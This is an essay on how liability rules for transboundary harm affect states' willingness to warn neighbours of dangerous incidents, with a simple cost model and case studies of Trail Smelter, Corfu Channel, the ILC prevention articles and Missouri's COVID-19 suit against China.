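# Liability for Cross-Border Harm and the Willingness to Report Dangerous Incidents

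## Why a warning can cost the state that gives it

Cross-border harm, which treaties usually call transboundary harm, is damage that an activity in one country does to people, property or the environment in another. Xue (2003), in *Transboundary Damage in International Law*, sets four conditions for it: a physical link between the activity and the damage, a human cause, damage serious enough to call for legal action, and effects that cross a border. These conditions exclude earthquakes, which have no human cause, and currency policies that hurt foreign exporters, which have no physical link to the damage. The source state is the country where the activity takes place or that controls it, and the affected state is the country that suffers the damage. After an accident, the affected state wants a fast warning and compensation, but these aims can conflict because a warning that lets people abroad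 protect themselves may also give them evidence for a claim.

Suppose a tank at a chemical plant splits at two in the morning and several tonnes of solvent run into a river. The border is sixty kilometers downstream, and the first town beyond it gets its drinking water from the river. The environment ministry learns of the spill at four. If officials call their foreign counterparts now, the town can close its intakes before the solvent arrives, but the officials will also have told another government which plant leaked, what leaked and when the ministry knew. If they wait, the solvent may thin out, and nobody downstream may ever work out where it came from.

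### Three legal routes to payment

How expensive the call is depends partly on the legal route by which the town could get its money.

State responsibility is the duty of a state to repair harm caused by its own breach of international law. The affected state has to identify an obligation, show that the source state broke it, and connect the breach to the damage. The obligation to prevent harm abroad is one of due diligence, which sets a standard of conduct and does not guarantee results, so a polluted river does not prove a breach. The *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996), from the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, describes due diligence as reasonable efforts by a state to inform itself of the risks and to act on them in good time. The care a state owes increases with the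 danger and changes as technology and science advance. A low level of economic development counts in a state's favor but does not release it from the obligation. A government also cannot defend itself simply by showing that it took its usual care. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic matters, and the tribunal seems to have found that standard too narrow.

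Under this route, a record of the telephone call can help or hurt the source state. A prompt call is evidence of care, but a call two days later shows when officials knew and that they delayed. If the source state stays silent, the affected state has to prove its case without the source state's files. The International Court of Justice recognized this difficulty in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 and allowed victims to rely more on inference and circumstantial evidence.

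State liability is a state's duty to pay for harm even though it broke no rule. It is a form of strict liability, so the affected state would have to prove its loss and that the loss came from the source state, but not that the source state was at fault. By giving a warning, the source state concedes most of the second point. Such rules are rare. In 1996 the International Law Commission knew of only one multilateral treaty that imposed absolute liability on states, the convention on damage by space objects, and it thought a general rule of that kind "difficult, if not impossible, to sustain". Xue reaches a similar view from what states did after the Chernobyl accident. The argument for state liability rests on fairness and incentives, since without compensation a state can push part of its industry's costs onto foreigners who gain nothing from that industry and have no say in it.

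The Commission argued over this for years. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the work from 1997 until 2006, recounts the history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. His predecessor, Julio Barboza, began with strict liability for states, but met the objection that the activities were lawful. He ended by proposing that the source state answer for lapses in due diligence and the operator pay for the harm without proof of fault. Barboza also proposed in 1989 that a source state should have obligations only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the activity, and later reversed the burden, so that the law would presume knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary. Developing countries objected, with the Bhopal gas disaster in mind. An American company, Union Carbide, had controlled that plant, and a host government may have no means of learning the risks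 that a multinational brings with it. The objection is fair, but if a state pays only for what it knew, as under the original wording, it has a reason not to find out. The Commission eventually split the subject in two, finishing articles on prevention in 2001 and principles on the allocation of loss in 2006.

Civil liability is the duty of an operator, private or public, to compensate victims under national law, which treaties often harmonize. The operator is whoever commands or controls the hazardous activity when the incident happens. Where the statute makes liability strict, the town must prove damage and causation. Otherwise, it must also prove carelessness. Some treaties channel liability, placing all of it on one party, usually the operator, and shielding everyone else. Others require the state to pay whatever the operator cannot. Unlike in the first two routes, the call from the ministry's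 officials puts somebody else's money at risk, unless the state owns the plant.

### The choice as arithmetic

A simple model shows when these rules make silence cheaper than warning. Let D be the damages the source owes if others trace the harm to it, r the share of the harm that an early warning avoids, q the chance that others trace the harm without a warning, and s the extra penalty for having kept silent. A source that warns gives up its chance of escaping notice but pays only for the harm that remains, so warning costs D(1−r). A source that keeps silent pays nothing if nobody traces the harm and D+s if somebody does, so silence costs q(D+s) on average. Silence is therefore cheaper when q(D+s) < D(1−r).

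Suppose damages are 100 in any currency, a warning would avoid a fifth of the harm, the chance of discovery is 30%, and the penalty is 50.

| Case | Cost of warning | Cost of silence | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| D=100, r=0.2, q=0.3, s=50 | 80 | 45 | Silence |
| The same, with q=0.6 | 80 | 90 | Warning |
| q=0.3, and an operator or fund bears 90% of damages but none of the penalty | 8 | 18 | Warning |

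In the first case, the source saves 35 by saying nothing. The victims suffer harm of 100 instead of 80, and because they have only a 30% chance of tracing it, they can expect to recover 30. Warning becomes cheaper than silence only if the chance of discovery exceeds about 53%. If that chance stays at 30%, the penalty would have to rise from 50 to about 167, or the warning would have to avert more than 55% of the harm. Without a penalty for silence, warning is cheaper only if r + q > 1, where r is the share of harm that a warning averts and q is the chance of discovery. Few accidents that are hard to trace will meet this condition. A fixed penalty also has less effect as damages grow. With damages of 1,000 and everything else as in the first row, warning costs 800 and silence 315.

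In the third case, moving 90% of the damages to an operator or a compensation fund (money that an industry or a group of states puts aside to pay victims without a finding of blame) helps because the source still bears the full penalty for silence. If the fund paid 90% of the penalty too, warning would cost 8 and silence 4.5, and the source would again prefer silence. On these numbers, moving any share of the damages above 70% is enough.

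A fault standard has a similar effect, up to a point. Suppose the affected state has a one in four chance of proving a lack of due diligence, whether or not the source state warns. Expected damages fall to 25, so warning costs the source state 20 and silence costs it 22.5, and the careful official gives the warning. But if the contents of the warning raise the chance of proving fault to one in two, warning costs 40 while silence still costs 22.5. Whether a due diligence standard encourages warnings therefore depends on how far a court or negotiator may use the warning itself as proof of carelessness.

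### The economics of self-reporting

This reasoning comes from economists who study law enforcement inside one country. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that, since finding offenders is expensive, an authority should find only some of them and punish those heavily. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Kaplow and Shavell extended this approach to let offenders report themselves. In their model, a person who has done harm reports it only if the sanction for reporting is no greater than the sanction for getting caught multiplied by the chance of it happening. If a violator who stays silent faces a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 1,000, the authority can charge 100 to anyone who confesses. Confessing leaves the violator no better off than staying silent, so the law deters just as much, and the authority no longer spends money investigating people who have already confessed.

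The basic version assumes that people are neutral toward risk, that examinations are always accurate, and that fines cost nothing to impose. Kaplow and Shavell relax each assumption. If people dislike risk, confession becomes more attractive because it replaces an uncertain penalty with a fixed one. If examiners make mistakes, the advantage of self-reporting over ordinary enforcement grows. Administrative costs can erase that advantage, because the authority must process confessions in many cases it would otherwise never have seen. They also find that the discount for confessing should be largest when the authority has little evidence, and that in practice discounts are often too small to bring people forward. In a footnote, they add that early news of a toxic spill may help limit its effects, a benefit closer to the case of the burst tank.

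Malik studied self-reporting independently in 1993, in what Kaplow and Shavell describe as the only other article on the subject in the literature on law enforcement. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes 1999) contains the closest counterpart to the variable r in the model above. It assumes that cleaning up after a violation still does some good. A firm that hides its violation cleans up only if the authority catches it, so a rule that induces firms to report also gets more of the damage repaired.

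Kaplow and Shavell's remedy does not carry over neatly to harm abroad. Their authority sets both sanctions and can reduce the one for confessing without hurting anyone, because the money is a fine. Across a border there is usually no such authority, and the money is owed to victims. For a warning to cost the source state the same as silence in the first row of the table, its bill has to drop from 80 to 45. Unless someone else covers the other 35, the victims downstream bear that loss. The International Law Commission's 1996 draft touched on this problem. It left the amount of compensation to negotiation between the two states and listed, among the factors to weigh, how far the source state had helped the affected state to limit the harm. A warning would presumably earn some reduction under that factor. The draft also provided that victims should not bear the entire loss, but it did not specify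 how much of it they might bear.

Liability can also affect whether an incident is discovered at all. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, found that holding companies strictly liable for their employees' offenses can discourage monitoring. Monitoring deters some offenses, which lowers a company's expected liability, but it also uncovers offenses that still occur, which raises it. In their example, five employees misbehave if the company does not monitor, and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each offense, so the company expects to pay one fine, F. With monitoring, only three misbehave, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring. The company will not monitor at any level of fine, and a larger fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

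The result depends on the assumptions that the company maximizes profit, that the fine does not vary with the chance of detection, and that whatever the company learns might reach the government. When monitoring deters enough misconduct, the perverse effect does not stop the company from monitoring, but the company still monitors less than it should. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing and say that their analysis fits accidents only with some changes.

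They do not conclude that strict liability should be abandoned. It makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, and it relies on the company's own knowledge of how to prevent harm, which courts seldom have. A company that owed nothing if it behaved reasonably would produce too much of a dangerous product. They therefore favor a composite regime, with high penalties that are reduced, but not to zero, for companies that monitor, investigate and report. This is demanding for courts, which must decide what counts as adequate monitoring. The proposal also excludes outright rewards, because a company expecting a reward might encourage the misconduct it would later report. A state that inspects its chemical plants is not in exactly the same position, but the same logic applies, because inspection reports are the first documents a foreign claimant would ask for.

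Later work drops the assumption that source and authority meet only once, or that the source acts alone. Stafford's *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* finds that promising gentler future enforcement brings more disclosure of inadvertent violations, but that under reasonable conditions firms may disclose instead of complying. Neighboring states deal with each other repeatedly, so both effects could appear between them. When several parties share in causing harm, Landeo and Spier's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (2018) shows that leniency based on the order in which parties report sets off a race to report. There is also some evidence from real firms. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve their compliance. A domestic regulator oversaw these firms and rewarded them by moving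 its enforcement effort elsewhere.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model treats the source as a single actor that knows about the accident and counts only legal bills. Real governments also lose standing, export orders and tourists when they admit to a disaster. Let c be that further loss, which the source suffers whenever the truth comes out, whoever reveals it. In the third row of the table, where a fund had made warning cheaper than silence, warning now costs 8+c and silence 0.3(60+c). Once c passes about 14, silence is cheaper again. A country that fears for its food exports may stay quiet even though it will never pay a claim, and liability reform would not change that.

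It is harder to put a monetary value on military secrets. A government may hide an accident because the site itself is secret, and the law allows some secrecy of this kind. The International Law Commission would have let a source state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, provided that it cooperated in good faith and shared as much as it could. Habits of secrecy can also stop a warning without anyone weighing the consequences, as when a plant manager conceals a leak from the national government, which then has nothing to pass on. From outside, this looks exactly like a government cover-up. Kaplow and Shavell list ignorance among the reasons people fail to report, with the example of a firm that does not realize a chemical it uses is toxic.

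The model also leaves out how liability affects the chance of an accident. Lower damages may encourage candor after a spill but reduce care before it, which is why Arlen and Kraakman keep a residual liability in place.

Fear of a claim can explain a late warning only if the source knew in time to warn earlier and had something to lose by doing so. Four facts about each incident help test this explanation: when the source knew, when it warned, how others found out, and who paid. The time between the first two is the delay to be explained. How others found out gives a rough idea of q, the chance of discovery that officials may have assumed, and who paid shows how much of D the source itself had to bear.

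## The Trail Smelter arbitration and the 2001 articles on prevention

The rule that a state must not let its territory be a source of harm to its neighbors developed in a dispute over smoke from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia. The smelter processed zinc and lead ore in a gorge of the Columbia River, about 11 kilometers north of Washington State. In 1925 and 1927 its owner, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, raised two stacks to 125 meters and greatly increased production. Sulfur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930. Each ton of sulfur forms roughly two tons of sulfur dioxide, a gas that injures crops and trees, and the gas traveled south down the valley over American farms and forests.

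### A polluter that admitted the damage

According to the arbitral awards, published in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), the company heard about the damage from the people who suffered it. Suggestions that the fumes were harming property reached the smelter by 1925, and J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that the complaints were justified, and paid a number of farmers over about two years. In August 1928 local people formed a Citizens' Protective Association, whose members could not settle without its board's written consent, and the private payments stopped.

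In 1928 the United States and Canada referred the matter to the International Joint Commission, a body created under their 1909 treaty on boundary waters, which could investigate and make recommendations but not bind them. In February 1931 the commission assessed all damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. The two governments did not both accept its report, and in 1933 the United States complained that the smoke was still doing harm. Under a convention signed in April 1935, Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 and to let a tribunal of three decide what it owed for later damage. Canada paid that November, a year and a half before the tribunal first met.

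In April 1938 the tribunal awarded a further $78,000 for the period from January 1932 to October 1937, $16,000 of it for timberland and the rest for other land. The United States had claimed about $2.1 million with interest, so it received less than 4% of its claim. The tribunal rejected its claims for livestock, town property, lost business and the cost of the government's own investigations. EBSCO's *Arbitration Affirms National Responsibility for Pollution* gives the additional sum as $78,179.51, which matches the 1938 award plus two weeks' interest. In the final award of March 1941, the United States received nothing for the years after October 1937, because it had not proved that the fumes had injured anything in that time. In January 1950 it returned $8,828.19 of the compensation unused.

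In a passage of the 1941 award that lawyers still cite, the tribunal concluded that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The tribunal knew of no international decision on air pollution, so it drew on cases in which the US Supreme Court had settled disputes between American states. It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct even though a private company ran it. The tribunal required less proof of the amount of the loss, accepting a reasonable estimate once the United States had proved an injury.

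A high standard of proof matters most when the harm is hard to see. The United States also alleged that slag from the smelter was polluting the Columbia River, but it produced no evidence on which the tribunal could make a finding. For the timber claim, neither government had surveyed the forest at the start of 1932, so the tribunal started from a survey that the company had commissioned in 1927 and 1928. The polluter's own records were therefore used to calculate what Canada owed. This may have helped Canada, because the forester who made the survey thought much of the timber had little commercial value. But a company that expects its records to be used to calculate damages has a reason to keep fewer of them.

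The refusal to reimburse investigation costs could also matter in a case of concealment. The tribunal distinguished money spent on repairing damage from money spent on finding out whether damage exists and what caused it, and only the first could count as damage. An affected state that has to investigate for itself may therefore bear the cost even if it wins.

### The monitoring regime

In 1938 the tribunal thought it knew too little about the valley's weather to set permanent limits on the smelter. It ordered a trial period, during which two scientists tracked the gas with balloons, aircraft and automatic recorders. The permanent rules of 1941 limited how much sulfur the smelter could emit each hour, according to the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air. Recorders at three sites measured sulfur dioxide. The nearest, six miles below the smelter, sent its readings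 automatically to the plant's smoke control office. If it showed 0.3 parts per million or more for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavorable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulfur an hour, or stop them completely if the air was still.

The company also had to keep the records and send both governments a monthly summary of its sulfur balances, and investigators from either side could inspect the plant, which left little room for concealment. The United States had also asked for a fixed payment whenever the readings passed a set level. The tribunal refused because such a rule would hamper the smelter unnecessarily. A bad reading therefore required the company to reduce its emissions but did not by itself require it to pay. Compensation for future damage would depend on a separate arrangement between the two governments. The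 tribunal was concerned with production rather than candor, but its rule had the useful effect of letting the operator record a bad hour without incurring an automatic charge.

The Trail Smelter case provides little evidence on whether liability discourages warnings. The company knew of the damage by 1926 at the latest, and the farmers had already seen it in their fields, so a warning could not have told them much. The harm was visible, it went on for years, and the company had admitted it. In the terms of the earlier model, the chance of discovery was close to 1, and silence would have saved the company nothing. The two sides argued about how much damage the smoke had done. Canada paid $428,000 before interest, on top of what the company had paid the farmers directly.

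### From the award to the 2001 articles

The International Law Commission took up harm from lawful activities in 1978 and later cited the Trail Smelter award in support of a duty to prevent such harm. It had more difficulty settling what should happen to a state that neglects this duty. As Pemmaraju recounts, Robert Quentin-Baxter, who first led the work, proposed a duty to inform neighbors of danger, but failure to take a required step would "not in itself give rise to any right of action". His successor, Barboza, wanted to remove that sentence, though he would have allowed a claim only if the failure had led to harm. Some members wanted precise duties with legal sanctions. Others replied that states often fall short because they lack knowledge, technology or money, and preferred openness and incentives, with sanctions as a last resort.

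The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) contains nineteen articles, which cover lawful activities that involve a risk of significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must flow from that quality. Like Xue's physical link, this test excludes harm from economic policy. The Commission gives the example of a weapons stockpile. The test covers the risk that the explosives might blow up by accident but not the risk of war, because storing weapons does not mean that anyone will fire them at a neighbor. It is unsettled whether harm done by software would meet the test. "Significant" means more than detectable but not necessarily serious, a lower threshold than in the Trail Smelter award.

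Under the basic duty in Article 3, the source state, which the Commission calls the state of origin, must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad or at least to minimize the risk. The standard is due diligence. Ignorance is a poor defense because the Commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer would have seen, and it expects states to keep looking for dangerous activities they have not yet identified.

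The other duties apply at different stages of a hazardous plant's life. The state must require authorization before the plant opens or makes a major change, and must apply the same requirement to existing plants. It must base its decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the neighbor, share the technical information, and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding. The neighbor can demand consultations but has no veto. Once the plant is running, both states must exchange "in a timely manner" information useful for preventing harm. This duty continues after closure if the site still needs monitoring, as with nuclear waste.

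Article 14 contains the exception mentioned earlier for national security and industrial secrets, and also covers intellectual property. The Commission called the exception narrow. A state that relies on it must still share what it can, such as a general description of the risk and of the kind and extent of harm that might follow. The Commission's commentary applies the exception to notice of planned activities, the exchange of information and information for the public, but does not mention emergency warnings. A secretive government could still cite Article 14 to withhold a warning, because the article's wording does not limit the exception to those three cases.

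Article 17 requires the source state to notify any state likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means, at its disposal", and to provide "all relevant and available information". The Commission explains that "without delay" means immediately upon learning of the emergency. An emergency may have natural or human causes, and it counts even if forecasts or warning systems showed that it was imminent.

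The duty to notify under Article 17 begins when the state learns of the emergency. If a plant manager hides a leak from the ministry for two days, the ministry may not have broken Article 17, although its failure to monitor the plant could breach other articles. The Commission also left compensation out of the provision. It says that emergency measures are "without prejudice to any claims of liability", so a state neither gives up a defense nor gains protection by warning. The nineteen articles do not prevent the affected state from using the warning as evidence.

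### The double bind

In the earlier example of the burst solvent tank, the ministry learns of the spill at four in the morning. If it waits until noon to call the town downstream, it breaches the duty to notify, regardless of what caused the leak. If it calls at once and shares what it knows, it may reveal that the state had already broken another rule.

| Earlier duty | What a frank warning might reveal |
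|---|---|
| Take all appropriate measures (Article 3) | Inspectors had reported the weak tank and nobody acted |
| Authorize the activity (Article 6) | The plant had no permit, or had outgrown it |
| Assess the risk and notify the neighbor (Articles 7 and 8) | The neighbor had never heard of the plant |
| Exchange information (Article 12) | There had been earlier leaks |

A state could limit the damage to itself by reading Article 17 narrowly and disclosing only the substance, quantity, place and time. The town can close its intakes with those facts and does not need the permit file. But they also identify the plant, and the other questions will follow.

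Plakokefalos argues in *Prevention Obligations in International Environmental Law* that each duty of prevention is both a separate rule and a criterion for deciding whether a state has acted with due diligence. He discusses notification of planned projects, but on the same reasoning, late notification of an emergency would count against a state twice, as a breach of the duty to notify and as evidence of carelessness.

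A state has the strongest reason to stay silent when it has been careless. In the earlier example, damages are 100, an early warning would prevent a fifth of the harm, and there is a 30% chance that others trace the harm without a warning. The calculation here also assumes that there is no extra penalty for silence and that a tribunal always recognizes a breach once the affected state has traced the harm. A state that took due care pays nothing if it warns. If it stays silent, it pays 6 on average, because it has a 30% chance of having to pay for the 20 of harm that a warning would have prevented. A careless state pays 80 if it warns and 30 on average if it does not.

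When officials decide whether to report an incident, they may not know whether investigators will judge their state careful or careless. On these numbers, silence costs less on average if they think the chance of a finding of carelessness is above about 11%. Due diligence is a flexible standard that courts apply in hindsight, so few officials could be confident that the chance is lower than that.

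A heavy penalty for silence would change the result, but the cases on notification show little sign of one. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly before authorizing mills on their shared river. As Pemmaraju describes it, the Court found no breach of the substantive duties and treated its own declaration as a sufficient remedy. In another case, described by Plakokefalos, an international commission found that Ukraine should have notified Romania about a canal in the Danube delta. Ukraine promised an environmental assessment but apparently did not revisit the process it had already followed. Both disputes concerned planned projects. If a ministry reported an accident late and people drank poisoned water as a result, a tribunal might well order compensation for the additional harm, but this would be the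 20 already counted in the example, with no added penalty.

### The articles' status and the 2025 climate opinion

The Commission drafted the articles as a framework convention, but governments have not adopted them as one. The General Assembly took note of them and later annexed them to its resolution 62/68. The text that the Commission published in 2001 as *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* gives no date of entry into force. The articles therefore bind states only where they match customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. Plakokefalos argues that all the duties of prevention have become custom, but in a weak form that almost always favors the source state or gives it the last word. The duty to warn in an emergency has stronger support as custom. The Commission described notification as well established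 in environmental emergencies and traced the wider duty to warn to the Corfu Channel judgment of 1949.

The International Court of Justice gave the basic duty of prevention further authority in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, a unanimous advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly and delivered on July 23, 2025. The Court held that customary law obliges states to prevent significant transboundary harm, including harm from greenhouse gases. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, highlights the finding that states owe this obligation *erga omnes*, to the international community as a whole. In general, a state may object to the breach of such an obligation even if it has suffered no damage. A government that hides a danger could then face questions from other states as well as the one downstream.

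*The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, by the law firm Hausfeld, explains that the Court's due diligence standard requires states to adopt rules and measures that reduce the risk of significant harm, and that the quality of those measures helps show whether a state has met its duty. A careful government can therefore point to its rules and measures after an accident, and an affected state knows which documents to request.

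The opinion is not binding, and the questions put to the Court were about climate change. Like the smoke from Trail, greenhouse gas emissions can be detected without an urgent warning. Compensation also still depends on proof. According to China Daily, the Court requires a causal link between the wrongful act and the injury. After a sudden accident, the source state often holds the records that would establish that link.

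## Paying for silence: Corfu Channel and the COVID-19 lawsuits

Britain sued Albania after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and Missouri sued China in 2020 over the COVID-19 pandemic. Both argued that the other side had known of a danger and kept quiet. Britain won on that ground but waited almost half a century to be paid. Missouri lost on that ground but won a judgment of about $24 billion on another, and it has not collected any of the money.

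### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The North Corfu Channel runs between the Greek island of Corfu and the Albanian coast. The British navy swept it for mines in 1944, checked it again in early 1945 and considered it safe. In May 1946 an Albanian battery fired at two British cruisers there, and Albania then demanded that foreign ships ask permission before entering its waters. Britain refused. On October 22 it sent two cruisers and two destroyers through, partly to see how Albania would react. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Bay of Saranda, and the *Volage* struck another while towing it. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later its minesweepers cut loose 22 recently laid mines in the same channel.

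Albania had no navy, and Britain suspected that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines. A former Yugoslav officer testified for Britain that he had seen the mines being loaded. In the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the judges found this evidence too weak for so grave a charge and left open who had laid the mines. Britain's fallback argument was that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge. Whether Albania knew became the deciding question, because its own counsel accepted that the government would be responsible if it had known in time to warn the British ships.

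The Court did not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they lay in its waters, and it left the burden of proof with Britain. But because a state that alone controls a territory also controls most of the evidence there, the Court let Britain rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. Those inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania also could not simply answer that it knew nothing, since a state in its position may have to explain what it did to find out.

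Much of the evidence came from Albania's own behavior. Its diplomatic notes and gunfire showed that it had watched the channel closely since May 1946, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement. After the British sweep, Albania protested to the United Nations about the British ships but not about the minefield, although mines laid without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Greece appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, while Albania opened no inquiry.

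The Court also sent experts to the coast. They estimated that the minelayers would have spent at least two hours in the area and passed within about 500 meters of the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, they had a blacked-out motor vessel sail past a lookout post at St. George's Monastery. Observers heard the engine at 1,800 meters and could see the vessel at up to about 1,900 meters. The experts concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch with binoculars in ordinary weather must have noticed the operation.

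The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. Judge Zoričić dissented. He pointed out that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night, and that an inexperienced new government might behave oddly without having anything to hide. His first objection is harder to answer because the experts' conclusion depended on those conditions.

According to the Court, Albania should have announced the minefield to shipping in general and warned the approaching warships. The Court derived these duties from elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Albania had almost two hours to warn the ships, even if the mines had been laid only the night before. Lookouts reported the British ships at about one in the afternoon, and Albania did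 nothing before the *Saumarez* struck a mine shortly before three.

Fear of a compensation claim is a poor explanation for that silence, because a warning would probably have prevented the explosions, leaving no damage to pay for. The Court suggested that Albania might have wanted to keep the circumstances of the minelaying secret, and a warning would have led Britain to ask who had laid the mines.

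The word "knowingly" gives governments a reason to avoid monitoring their own territory. Albania's lookouts and strict control of the channel helped prove that it knew about the mines, so a government without lookouts would have been harder to hold responsible. Arlen and Kraakman found the same problem in companies that avoid monitoring their employees. The 2001 articles on prevention reduce this problem because their test is what a properly informed observer would have seen.

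The Court was more lenient when Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing naval secrecy. It drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal. But the Court unanimously held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping for mines in November over Albania's objections. Britain had defended the operation as a way to secure evidence before anyone removed it. The only remedy was a declaration, and the judges still relied on what the minesweepers had found.

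In December 1949 the Court awarded Britain £843,947, slightly less than the £875,000 Britain had originally claimed. Albania denied that the Court had the power to set an amount, took no part in that stage of the case, and did not pay. In response, Britain blocked the return of Albanian gold that German forces had looted from Rome during the war. The two governments settled in 1992, and Albania paid $2 million in 1996, fifty years after the explosions. The award was worth about $2.4 million at the 1949 exchange rate, so Britain recovered less than the original sum even before adjusting for inflation.

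### Missouri's claims against China

Missouri sued nine Chinese defendants in April 2020, including the national government, the Communist Party, the city of Wuhan and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The state alleged that the virus had escaped from the institute through negligence, that China had let it spread while hiding it from other countries, and that China had meanwhile bought up masks and other protective equipment. None of the defendants appeared in court.

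Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, plaintiffs can sue a foreign state in American courts only if an exception in the statute applies. A district judge dismissed all of Missouri's case against China. On appeal, Stras (2024), writing for the court in *State of Missouri v. People's Republic of China*, considered two exceptions.

The exception for torts does not cover harm from discretionary decisions, meaning choices officials make on policy grounds. Stras held that every act Missouri complained of was discretionary, including the decisions to allow large gatherings in Wuhan and to take legal action against doctors who tried to share information. As far as the court could tell, Chinese rules neither required nor prohibited any of these acts. On this reasoning, the exception also does not cover harm from a government's decision to delay a warning.

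The exception for commercial activity requires a direct effect in the United States. Stras found that too many steps lay between Wuhan and Missouri's losses. An infected person had to leave China, the virus had to reach the United States and then Missouri, governments had to issue stay-at-home orders, and people had to follow them. The claims based on research, health care and censorship all failed for this reason.

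Only the claim about hoarding protective equipment survived. A private company might also buy masks and take over factories, and the resulting shortage reached Missouri without anyone else having to act. China's concealment still mattered somewhat, because Stras reasoned that China could corner the market while other countries knew less about the virus. But under this ruling, a government that hid an outbreak and bought no masks would have been immune.

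The case then went back to the district court. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit*, Missouri changed the legal basis of its hoarding claim just before trial from tort to antitrust law, which allows triple damages. On March 7, 2025, the court accepted that Missouri had lost or would lose $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, and that it had overpaid for equipment by about $123 million. The court tripled the sum, for a total of $24,488,825,457. The blog calls the calculation "fanciful" because the court did not separate the effects of hoarding from other causes, such as Missouri's own late stay-at-home order.

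### When China knew

*State of Missouri v. People's Republic of China* (2025), decided by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, contains detailed findings about concealment, although the judgment was for hoarding. The court found that two Wuhan hospitals were isolating staff with suspected infections by December 25, 2019, and that Chinese officials had a nearly complete genome of the virus by December 27. China publicly acknowledged the outbreak on December 31 but denied until January 20 that people could infect each other. Going by these dates, China took about a week to disclose the outbreak and almost four weeks to disclose the more important fact that it was contagious.

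The court went further and found that China's actions "strongly" suggested knowledge as early as September 2019. The evidence for this is much weaker. It includes a Wuhan professor's remark, which he later tried to retract, about one suspected case, and the US State Department's statement that it had reason to believe several researchers at the institute fell ill that autumn.

As in the Corfu case, the judge inferred knowledge from conduct, reasoning that officials would not have quarantined doctors and closed schools unless they believed the disease was contagious. But Albania had lawyers and witnesses to contest such inferences, and the international judges tested theirs at the site, whereas the Missouri court accepted one side's uncontested evidence. As the Transnational Litigation Blog points out, it also treated nine defendants as one, although what local officials knew does not show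 what Beijing knew. A 2020 American intelligence report found that local officials had hidden information from the central government.

There is less doubt over how the World Health Organization (WHO) first heard about the outbreak. According to its own chronology, its office in China found a notice about the pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission on December 31. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day, and they replied on January 3.

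### Collecting the judgment

Seizing a foreign state's property is even harder than suing the state. The property of the Chinese government, its ministries and its local governments is immune from seizure unless they used it to hoard equipment, and the Transnational Litigation Blog says it is hard to imagine any that would qualify. The Wuhan institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have less protection because they are separate legal entities. If they do business in the United States, Missouri could try to seize any property they own there.

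Yet Missouri left both of them out when it sent the judgment to six of the nine defendants, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* noted. The Missouri Attorney General's Office nevertheless announced that it would begin seizing "Chinese-owned assets" once a court certified that it had met the requirements. American law allows it to take only the defendants' own property, so it could not seize a farm owned by another Chinese company. In November 2025 Mississippi won a similar default judgment for about $25 billion. The federal court there said in its *Memorandum Opinion and Judgment* (2025) that it had to accept the state's factual allegations as true, except on the amount of damages.

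The Wuhan city government, the institute and the academy responded with their own lawsuit, filed in Wuhan in April 2025. They accused Missouri and its former attorneys general of defamation for alleging a cover-up and hoarding, and they say that China reported the outbreak promptly. Missouri announced the suit that December, according to Hollingsworth (2025), *Missouri is trying to collect on a $25 billion court judgment*. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit* considers the motives for both lawsuits largely political and expects the Wuhan court to accept the plaintiffs' story as uncritically as the American court accepted Missouri's. It also warns that if Missouri seized property that should be immune, Chinese courts could deny immunity to American property in China, including property that doesn't belong to Missouri.

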